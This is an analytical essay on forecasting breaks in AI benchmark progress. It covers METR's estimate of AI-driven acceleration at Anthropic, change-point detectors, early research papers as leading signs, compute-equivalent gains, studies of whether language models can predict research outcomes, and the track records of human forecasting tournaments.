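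Nearly all of this variation came from the later slope. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6. Over two months, an error of one point in its score changes the estimated rate by 6 points a year. The score was also very uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

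Anthropic checked whether the result depended on particular groups of benchmarks or models. It also repeated the calculation for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This is a good way to look for false alarms, but the company has released few record-setting models to test it on.

Anthropic concluded that the bend was real but that AI had not caused it. In interviews with Anthropic, the people involved attributed the gains to human research done without much help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public.

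Two of its other arguments are easier to assess. A slope that ends at Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, so any effect of Mythos Preview on research would appear later. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power.

Other data did not settle whether progress had sped up. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error. At an 80% success rate, it was on the trend or slightly below it.

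The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, made a lasting acceleration look less likely. It scored about 1 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. But Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only record-setting models and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. A detector with this restriction can therefore miss evidence against an acceleration it has flagged.

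### METR's assessment in November 2026

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on the AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval excludes a ratio of one, which would mean a steady rate, but the lowest estimate is close to it. The interval, like the prediction intervals discussed earlier, does not include the uncertainty about which method to use.

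The main new data were scores from models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz reports that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also made a single jump at Mythos Preview much less plausible as a full explanation, because later models kept improving faster than the old trend. A mixture of a jump and a faster trend is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well.

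Two of the unreleased models may not be independent evidence of a faster trend. dprkay suspects they are versions of public models, because they have the same dates as those models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

The result also depends on whose models are in the series. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that began that year, nostalgebraist offered a different explanation for METR's findings. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. The break at Anthropic might therefore be the same effect of reinforcement learning, a year later.

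If so, a detector would find a smaller change in the industry-wide record than in Anthropic's own, because OpenAI had already raised the industry's rate. EconoTimes reports that METR cautioned that Anthropic's slower earlier growth and overfitting to benchmarks could each have inflated the estimate.

METR nevertheless estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

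Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning about the cause. They can refit the published graph, as dprkay did, but they can't test the unreleased models or examine the internal benchmarks. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

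The threshold of 2 was again hard to apply. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Measurements this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that depends on the difference should specify what happens when the estimate is close to the threshold.

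This case also shows roughly how long the delay is in practice. If the acceleration began in October 2025, Anthropic published its first sign of it six months later and METR published a fuller estimate after 13 months, both using access to internal data. Outsiders were further behind, since Anthropic had started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card.

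### Two metrics from the same test

Whether a detector finds a break can depend on which measure of performance it is applied to, even when the models and tasks are the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design machine-learning experiments. On each of eight research tasks, the tested model proposed experiments, and a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. The researchers gave each attempt 40 hours on one graphics processor and compared the models with the best attempts by human experts.

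They calculated two metrics from these attempts. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model makes progress relative to an expert. If an expert needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of how much computation the model used.

Jaffe and Sherburn then used a Chow test with an unknown date:

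| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Significant break | Yes, 11 December 2025 (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.12) |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months | |

GPT-5.2 was released on that date. The compute multiplier's trend also breaks at GPT-5.2 when it is plotted against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. A general speed-up in AI would have raised the multiplier and the index together, so it can't be the whole explanation.

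The two results are compatible, since models may have become much quicker at reaching an expert's score without ending up far above it. The performance multiplier showed no significant break, but its rate may still have changed, because the test used at most 17 frontier models. The old rate of the compute multiplier is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months for its doubling time.

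Forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of metric. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present this as a simple extrapolation, not a forecast. TasteVal appeared in October 2026, ten months after the break, so the test came too late to serve as a warning.

### Could a detector have helped in the earlier cases?

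No detector could have given advance warning of the earlier breaks from the benchmark's own scores. Most of those series were also too short for a detector to be useful just after the break:

| Break | Earlier scores in the series | Just after the break |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 1 | No trend to compare with |
| MATH with code, 2023 | 2 | No estimate of the noise |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 2 in each series | No estimate of the noise |
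| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 3 | Interval covers almost every possible score |
| Reasoning models on the ECI, 2024 | 10 | Later record still inside the 90% interval |

A line fits any two scores perfectly, so two scores give no way to estimate the noise around a trend. Three scores allow an estimate, but it is too imprecise to be useful. On the logit scale, the 95% prediction interval from the three ARC-AGI-3 records before Astra runs from practically 0% to practically 100%, so even a score of 99.9% would not be a statistically significant break from the trend.

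People recognised these jumps at once because they used knowledge from outside the series. The contest forecasters had given probabilities for the MATH score, so anyone could compare Minerva's result with those forecasts on the day of its release. Experience with other benchmarks also suggests that a 70-point rise in seven months, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, is rare. A forecaster could build this knowledge into a detector by estimating the noise from similar benchmarks, though the result would depend on which benchmarks the forecaster treated as similar.

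A detector would also flag changes in the test procedure, such as Astra's new harness on ARC-AGI-3 or METR's new set of tasks. The first step after an alarm should therefore be to check whether the procedure changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to change-point detection because its series is longer, but its scores vary too much to detect a break quickly. A cumulative sum could have helped by adding up how far several models scored above the trend. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also scored well above it, so a threshold low enough to flag the reasoning models early might well have produced a false alarm in 2023.

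## Published research as an early sign of a break

Researchers often publish a technique months before anyone uses it to set a record, so a forecaster who follows their work may learn of a break before it affects any score. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break successfully. Slightly reworded, they are:

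1. The break has causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has this information when making the forecast.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. There is a practical way to choose that model.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to be useful and comes with a correct measure of its uncertainty.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which followed an undersea earthquake off Sumatra, illustrates the conditions. Nobody had the information needed to predict the earthquake. Once it had begun, instruments at sea could have provided the data to warn people on other coasts, but only the Pacific had such instruments at the time. The tsunami was therefore predictable, but nobody was collecting the data needed to predict it.

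Castle and colleagues also distinguish the regular forces in a series from the causes of its breaks. Demand for money, for example, normally depends on prices, incomes and interest rates, but the relationship shifted when a 1984 banking act allowed ordinary deposits to pay interest. An economist could have learned about the act in advance, but only by reading about legislation as well as prices. For AI benchmarks, the regular forces include model size and training computation, while new techniques cause many of the breaks. Castle and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they have no clear-cut economic example of a break that was forecast in advance.

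### What researchers had published before each break

By the time Google released Minerva, most of its components had appeared separately. In October 2021, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K also described a verifier, a second model that rates many candidate solutions and picks the best. A month later, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting and PaLM followed in the first four months of 2022.

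Reasoning models have a longer history. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem and filtered them. *STaR* (2022) trained a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied how far developers can trade computation during training for computation while the model answers. Ryan Greenblatt then showed how much GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI could rise with extra computation.

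The table counts the calendar months from each publication to the break:

| Break | Earlier publication | Date | Months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH, June 2022 | Verifiers for GSM8K | October 2021 | 8 |
| | Scratchpads | November 2021 | 7 |
| | Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | 5 |
| | Majority voting | March 2022 | 3 |
| | PaLM | April 2022 | 2 |
| MATH with code, August 2023 | PAL and Program of Thoughts | November 2022 | 9 |
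| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | AlphaCode | February 2022 | 34 |
| | *STaR* | March 2022 | 33 |
| | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | May 2023 | 19 |
| | Villalobos and Atkinson | July 2023 | 17 |
| | Greenblatt's result | June 2024 | 6 |

For o1-preview, the first reasoning model, the last five lags are three months shorter.

None of these publications could have helped the forecasters in the 2021 contest. *Forecasting newsletter September 2021* (2021), dated 1 October, already discussed Steinhardt's article about their predictions, and the earliest paper in the table came out later in October. The contest forecasts therefore did not meet the third condition. Only someone who updated a forecast during the following months could have used the papers, and most of the useful ones appeared in the five months before Minerva.

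The lags for reasoning models are much longer, probably because those models needed more than a new prompt. Any developer could try chain-of-thought prompting on an existing model within days, but training a model on its own reasoning takes more work and gives little benefit until the model can solve some hard problems by itself. A long lag gives more warning but makes the timing harder to forecast. Someone who read *STaR* in March 2022 and expected a break within a year would have been off by a year and a half.

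### How well the papers indicated the size of the gain

A forecaster can estimate a technique's effect on one benchmark from its effect on another. In the March 2022 paper, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 0.81 on the logit scale. Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with a single answer per problem, and adding 0.81 to the logit of that score predicts 53% with voting. The actual score was 50.3%, so the paper gave a good indication of what voting would add.

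However, nobody outside Google knew the 33.6% figure. The best available substitute was OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% on MATH when the Minerva team tested it. Adding the same gain from voting gives a prediction of 35%. That is well below Minerva's score, because no earlier paper had shown how much Google's mathematical text would help, but it is nearly three times the contest forecast of 12.7%. Nobody had published davinci-002's score before Minerva came out, though anyone willing to pay for the computation could have measured it.

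The 2022 papers on code support a wide range of predictions for MATH. Writing programs raised Codex's score by 0.39 logits on GSM8K and by 1.66 logits on a version with larger numbers. Adding these gains to GPT-4's 42.2% on MATH gives a prediction between 52% and 79%, and GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7%. To narrow this range, forecasters would have had to judge how much difficult calculation MATH contains. Earlier tests of calculators would have misled them, because a calculator had added less than two points to PaLM's score on GSM8K.

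Greenblatt's result was the clearest sign before o3, because it showed that GPT-4o's direct score was a poor guide to what more computation could achieve. But Greenblatt's system wrote thousands of short programs per puzzle, whereas o3 wrote long chains of thought, so the June result gave much less reason to expect rapid progress from a general model that December than to expect rapid progress at all.

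### Measuring techniques in training computation

These estimates only work if the two benchmarks are similar. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put techniques for different tasks on one scale. They collected published results for methods that improve a model after its main training, such as prompts, tools and further training on special data. For each, they asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement:

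compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. A technique that helps as much as training with five times the computation has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, having the verifier judge every step instead of only the final answer added about 8 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark. A model trained with about 200 times as much computation as a smaller one scored 20 points higher. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much computation.

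Often Davidson and colleagues could only give a lower limit, because they compared a small model that used the technique with a larger one that did not. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Verifier that rates 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
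| Verifier trained on each step | About 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Training on the model's own checked programs | Over 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Minerva's mathematical text | Over 67 on MATH | 10% | Unchanged |
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | From 1 (no gain) to over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |

The gains were large, and the training typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. A curve based on training computation alone would therefore miss many of the improvements available to developers. Davidson and colleagues predicted that such improvements would continue. They thought voting might be a one-time gain, but saw more room for progress in training data and tools. OpenAI's results the following year fit this quite well, since most of o1's lead over GPT-4o on the AIME came from what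 it did within a single answer rather than from voting.

Compute-equivalent gain works badly as a measure when more training computation hardly helps. On MATH, a 67-fold increase in PaLM's training computation added only 7.3 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. Training on mathematical text added 12.6 points to the smallest PaLM model, which is equivalent to about 3.15 tenfold increases, or a roughly 1,400-fold gain. With voting as well, the gain is about a million-fold. Davidson and colleagues got similar figures, 1,700 and 1.2 million, and considered some of their estimates implausibly high. The figures are this large more because PaLM improved so little with size than because Minerva was so good.

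The estimates have other weaknesses. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which makes chain of thought look better by comparison, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it in a newer set of models. A technique's gains can also vary with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that depend on large amounts of computation from those that help models of all sizes, such as layer normalisation (a way of keeping signals inside a network at a steady size). A small experiment can give early warning only of advances that work at any size, and it can miss the others, as the failed test of written steps on GPT-2 shows.

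### From a catalogue to a forecast

A forecaster could use compute-equivalent gains to convert a new technique into years of progress. If the computation used for the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, a technique with a gain of G is worth

ln(G) / ln(g) years

of that growth. Suppose training computation quadruples every year. A gain of 5 then moves the trend forward by about 1.2 years, and a gain of 20 by about 2.2 years. The forecaster would also need the probability that developers adopt the technique before the forecast date, and an estimate of how much it overlaps with techniques they already use.

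The hardest part is estimating how much the gains from different techniques overlap. Two independent techniques with gains of 5 each would have a combined gain of 25, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the real figure is usually much lower. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

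In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to turn the catalogue into a trend over time. They had to guess many of the parameters, and their "average task" was poorly defined. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments. The catalogue provided relevant information but not yet a usable model, so it met the second and third conditions but not the fourth or fifth.

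By December 2023 the catalogue already included written reasoning, verifiers, heavy sampling and training on a model's own correct solutions, which are the main ideas behind the reasoning models that appeared within a year. But they did not stand out in it. The largest gain in its summary table, over 3,900, was for InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions. That method brought no improvement on many language benchmarks.

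### Promising papers that led nowhere

The dated record includes only papers that look important now. Someone reading in 2022 or 2023 would also have seen many convincing papers that never led to a break. One example is Tree of Thoughts, which Davidson and colleagues describe. It has a model explore and rate many partial solutions. It did far better than chain of thought on number puzzles, small crosswords and a writing task, but used about 100 times as much computation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later learned to correct its own mistakes within a single long solution, without such a search.

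Techniques can also fail on tasks where they seem certain to help. Toolformer had access to a translation system but translated no better. Another method, which lets a model look up similar text as it writes, greatly improved predictions on one dataset but barely improved them on two others. These examples come from papers that also reported successes. Researchers seldom publish complete failures, so the share of ideas that disappoint is probably higher than published results suggest.

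Hindsight also makes it easy to exaggerate how closely an early paper anticipated what followed. It is unclear how much o1 owes to *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both came from OpenAI, and the paper used step-by-step feedback on mathematics, but OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, and DeepSeek needed to check only the final answer. The paper might have led a forecaster to expect progress in mathematical reasoning for partly the wrong reason. It still counts as an early sign, but deserves less weight than the voting paper, whose method Minerva is known to have used.

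The number of papers makes the selection problem worse. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) covers 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 in just four areas of AI research, though some may be counted in more than one area. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 papers will contribute to a break. A reader who recognises 80% of those and correctly rejects 95% of the others would have 8 real leads and about 500 false ones. A forecaster can reduce the number of false leads by waiting until a second group gets the same result or a large model uses the technique, but this leaves less warning time.

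### Advances that nobody published

Some breaks occur before the research behind them is public. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek described a comparable training method. Older papers contained the general idea, but no evidence that it worked at that scale. Anthropic attributed the gains of Claude Mythos Preview to research by its staff, but has not published the advances. Those advances preceded the model, so the break was predictable in principle, but only Anthropic had the information needed to predict it.

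When a company keeps a new technique secret, the first sign outsiders get is often a model that uses it. Even that sign can be hard to interpret. For example, o1-preview's modest score on ARC-AGI gave little hint of how o3 would perform three months later. A search of published research therefore can't show that no break is coming, especially if the companies with the strongest models keep their best methods secret.

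### Whether AI systems can foresee scientific advances

AI systems can read far more papers than any human forecaster, so researchers have tested whether these systems can also predict what the research will lead to. The broadest test appeared in May 2026 in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models questions based on 4,760 real advances from eight sciences, focusing on advances made after each model's training data ended. Some questions asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, and altered versions described results that had not happened.

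| Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? | About 45 to 53% correct | 50% by chance, 57% by always answering no |
| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 43 to 79% correct | 25% by chance |
| When will it appear? | Typically 4 to 26 months too late | |

GPT-5.4 was best at choosing the method, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. The multiple-choice questions are also easier than the real task, because one of the options is always right. When the models had to propose a method themselves, their proposals were usually plausible but seldom resembled the one that worked. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance.

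The models predicted dates that were too late even for a benchmark record only a month away. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. The contest forecasters made a similar mistake on MATH, so replacing people with these models would not have removed the bias.

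In a smaller test, human participants with the same background material correctly judged whether an AI advance would happen in 73% of cases, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, they answered after many of the events had taken place. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the results. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

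Zhong and colleagues tested a more open-ended kind of foresight. They gave models the research published up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. As a baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched the later papers more often on the problem than on the method. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since researchers writing in 2026 could read each other's work during the year. Still, correctly predicting popular problems does little to help a forecaster who needs to know which technique will succeed.

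Comparing two ideas is easier than predicting a whole field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods from the same paper would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance. On a subset of 45 pairs, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a vote among five experts, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished research ideas, the system scored 63.6%. That result may be the best guide to real use, since published papers mostly contain ideas that worked.

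In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on results from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it shows that the model can learn what tends to work in a given period, but not that it can recognise the start of a new one.

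A break depends on the size of an improvement as well as on which idea works best. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five recent models predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change had an effect of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2.

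Still, a forecaster should not just scale the predictions up. Any imperfect predictor will underestimate the cases that turn out to be extreme, because it can't identify them all in advance. Fitting the line the other way round, to estimate the actual change from the prediction, gives Opus 5.5 a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so when it predicted a large change, the real one was somewhat smaller on average. The model struggles to tell which few ideas will have a large effect, which is what a forecaster looking for breaks needs to know.

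Forecasts of training runs have a similar gap. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions saved at least a third of the training budget when researchers chose among initial training runs. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its predictions were no better than keeping whichever runs were ahead. The method therefore helped least with the kind of training that produced a recent break, the reasoning models.

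Models can also make a literature search less useful by describing new work as familiar. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Combining the direct judgement with a separate check of each cited paper raised that share to 95%. A forecaster who uses AI to look for new techniques should therefore ask directly whether a technique has been studied before, instead of relying on a general summary.

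Access to records of past experiments improves predictions considerably. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 records of real AI experiments to measure how well Claude Opus 5 ranked new changes by their effect, scored so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Records from the same research setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. AI companies have many more such records than they publish, so the same model could probably foresee more inside a company than outside it.

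## How forecasters who followed the research did

Since 2022, people who follow AI research have predicted benchmark records fairly well one year ahead, at least in years without a new break. Their longer-range forecasts were often too low. The most detailed example of such forecasting is from Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group commissioned the 2021 contest on MATH. On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva's result, he forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023 and explained his reasoning.

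### A forecast from a list of improvements

Steinhardt and his group spent about an hour on the exercise. They listed relevant questions, looked up data, made initial forecasts, discussed them and then forecast again. For MATH, they started from Minerva's 50.3% and estimated how many points each likely improvement would add.

Some of the estimates came from Minerva's results. The 62-billion-parameter version made 256 attempts at each problem and chose an answer by voting. Choosing perfectly among those attempts would have added at least 25 points to its voting score, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8. Another estimate concerned PaLM, which had been trained on too little text for its size. Fixing that seemed to help about as much as making the model four times bigger. An 8.7-fold increase in size had added 7 points, and a fourfold increase is about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic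 scale (ln 4 / ln 8.7 = 0.64), so Steinhardt expected a gain of about 4 points.

The individual gains add up to roughly 23 points, but developers might not try every idea. Steinhardt therefore discounted the total and estimated a gain of 14 points at the 25th percentile, 21 at the median and 28 at the 80th, if a large organisation worked on the problem. The median gain would give a score of 71%.

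Steinhardt then checked this estimate against the trend. The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that rate gives 85.1%. A straight line on the logit scale gives 88%, so changing the axis would not have helped. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier rate, which again gives 71%.

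Steinhardt last checked how often relevant papers appear. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically about mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two are independent, the chance of neither appearing in a year is 6%. He settled on a higher figure, 12%, for the chance of no significant progress, because the two are probably correlated and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

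Combining all this, he got a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, and gave a 10% chance each to scores below 55% and above 90%. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so adjusting towards Metaculus had made his forecast slightly worse.

### Which improvements arrived

A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared his list with the way OpenAI's researchers had reached 69.6% using GPT-4. The last column gives his rough estimate of what each change had contributed:

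| Improvement | Expected points | Estimated actual points |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among answers than voting | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Enough training text for the model's size | About 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More training data in general | Not listed | 2 |

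Steinhardt's total was about right, but several of its parts were not. He had expected about 13 points from the first two improvements and about 10 from the others. He later estimated that the first two had lowered the score by a point and the others had raised it by 19. OpenAI's researchers did find a better method than voting, a verifier that added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the forecasting rules did not allow.

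Steinhardt had also imagined that progress on chain of thought would come mainly from better prompts. Instead, the researchers had GPT-4 solve MATH's training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. They only wanted to teach it a consistent format. Steinhardt estimates that this step added 8 points, because a similar one had raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. OpenAI has published too few details about GPT-4 to check this or most of his other estimates, so the comparison is a weak test of his method.

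He found two mistakes in the list. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. For example, GPT-4's extra mathematical training covered only 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva.

### The same questions on Metaculus and Hypermind

For MMLU, Steinhardt began with two published models that had different strengths. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better in science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. It scored 75.0% on those, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla. Using the better model for each group of subjects would therefore add

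(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and bring the score to 74.2% without any new technique. Other likely improvements suggested about 79%. Adding a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate gave 85%. He chose a median of 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The main cause was the one he had expected, a larger model. GPT-4 reached the score without the better chain-of-thought prompts that he had also listed.

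Forecasters on Hypermind, the platform that had hosted the 2021 contest, gave a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU, lower than the two existing models could already achieve together. Steinhardt pointed this out in July, and Hypermind accepted forecasts until 14 August, but the actual score still fell far outside the final forecast distribution. Hypermind's July median for MATH, 64.1%, was also too low, but the actual score was within the forecast range.

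Metaculus users expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt on both benchmarks, and he judged that they had done slightly better overall. The two forecasts are not independent, since he had seen theirs.

Neither result shows that these forecasters could foresee a break. On the logit scale, the MATH record rose less than half as fast in the year to June 2023 as it did before and after. Metaculus's median forecast for June 2025 was also 88%, but OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% nine months before that date.

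### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and persuade one another. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers asked them many questions, including what the best MATH score would be in 2024.

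In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, so their forecasts gave little chance of even a 5-point rise in about two years. Many had probably not heard of Minerva, and some may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final round. One participant had read about the 2021 contest in the meantime and took its result as a warning not to underestimate progress. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts from the start, perhaps because more of them knew about Minerva.

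Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later gave the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

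Both groups underestimated progress on all four, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability. That could reflect better knowledge or just more optimism about their own field. The results on climate technology suggest that optimism played some part. The climate experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

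Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual one, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which favours such rules, so this result is only weak evidence about forecasting AI benchmarks.

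Experts who forecast benchmark scores more accurately could still misjudge what models would be able to do in practice. Cotra and Piper, on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, discussed a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

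### The survey for 2025

There is little to compare with o3's results in December 2024, because FrontierMath was so new and ARC Prize had given its expectations for ARC-AGI only in words. A survey by the website AI Digest, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025, came at about the same time as o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of its 421 participants with the results:

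| Benchmark | Before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it mostly concerned the 17 points of progress that came after o3. For the first few weeks, the survey showed participants the older scores, which may have lowered some forecasts.

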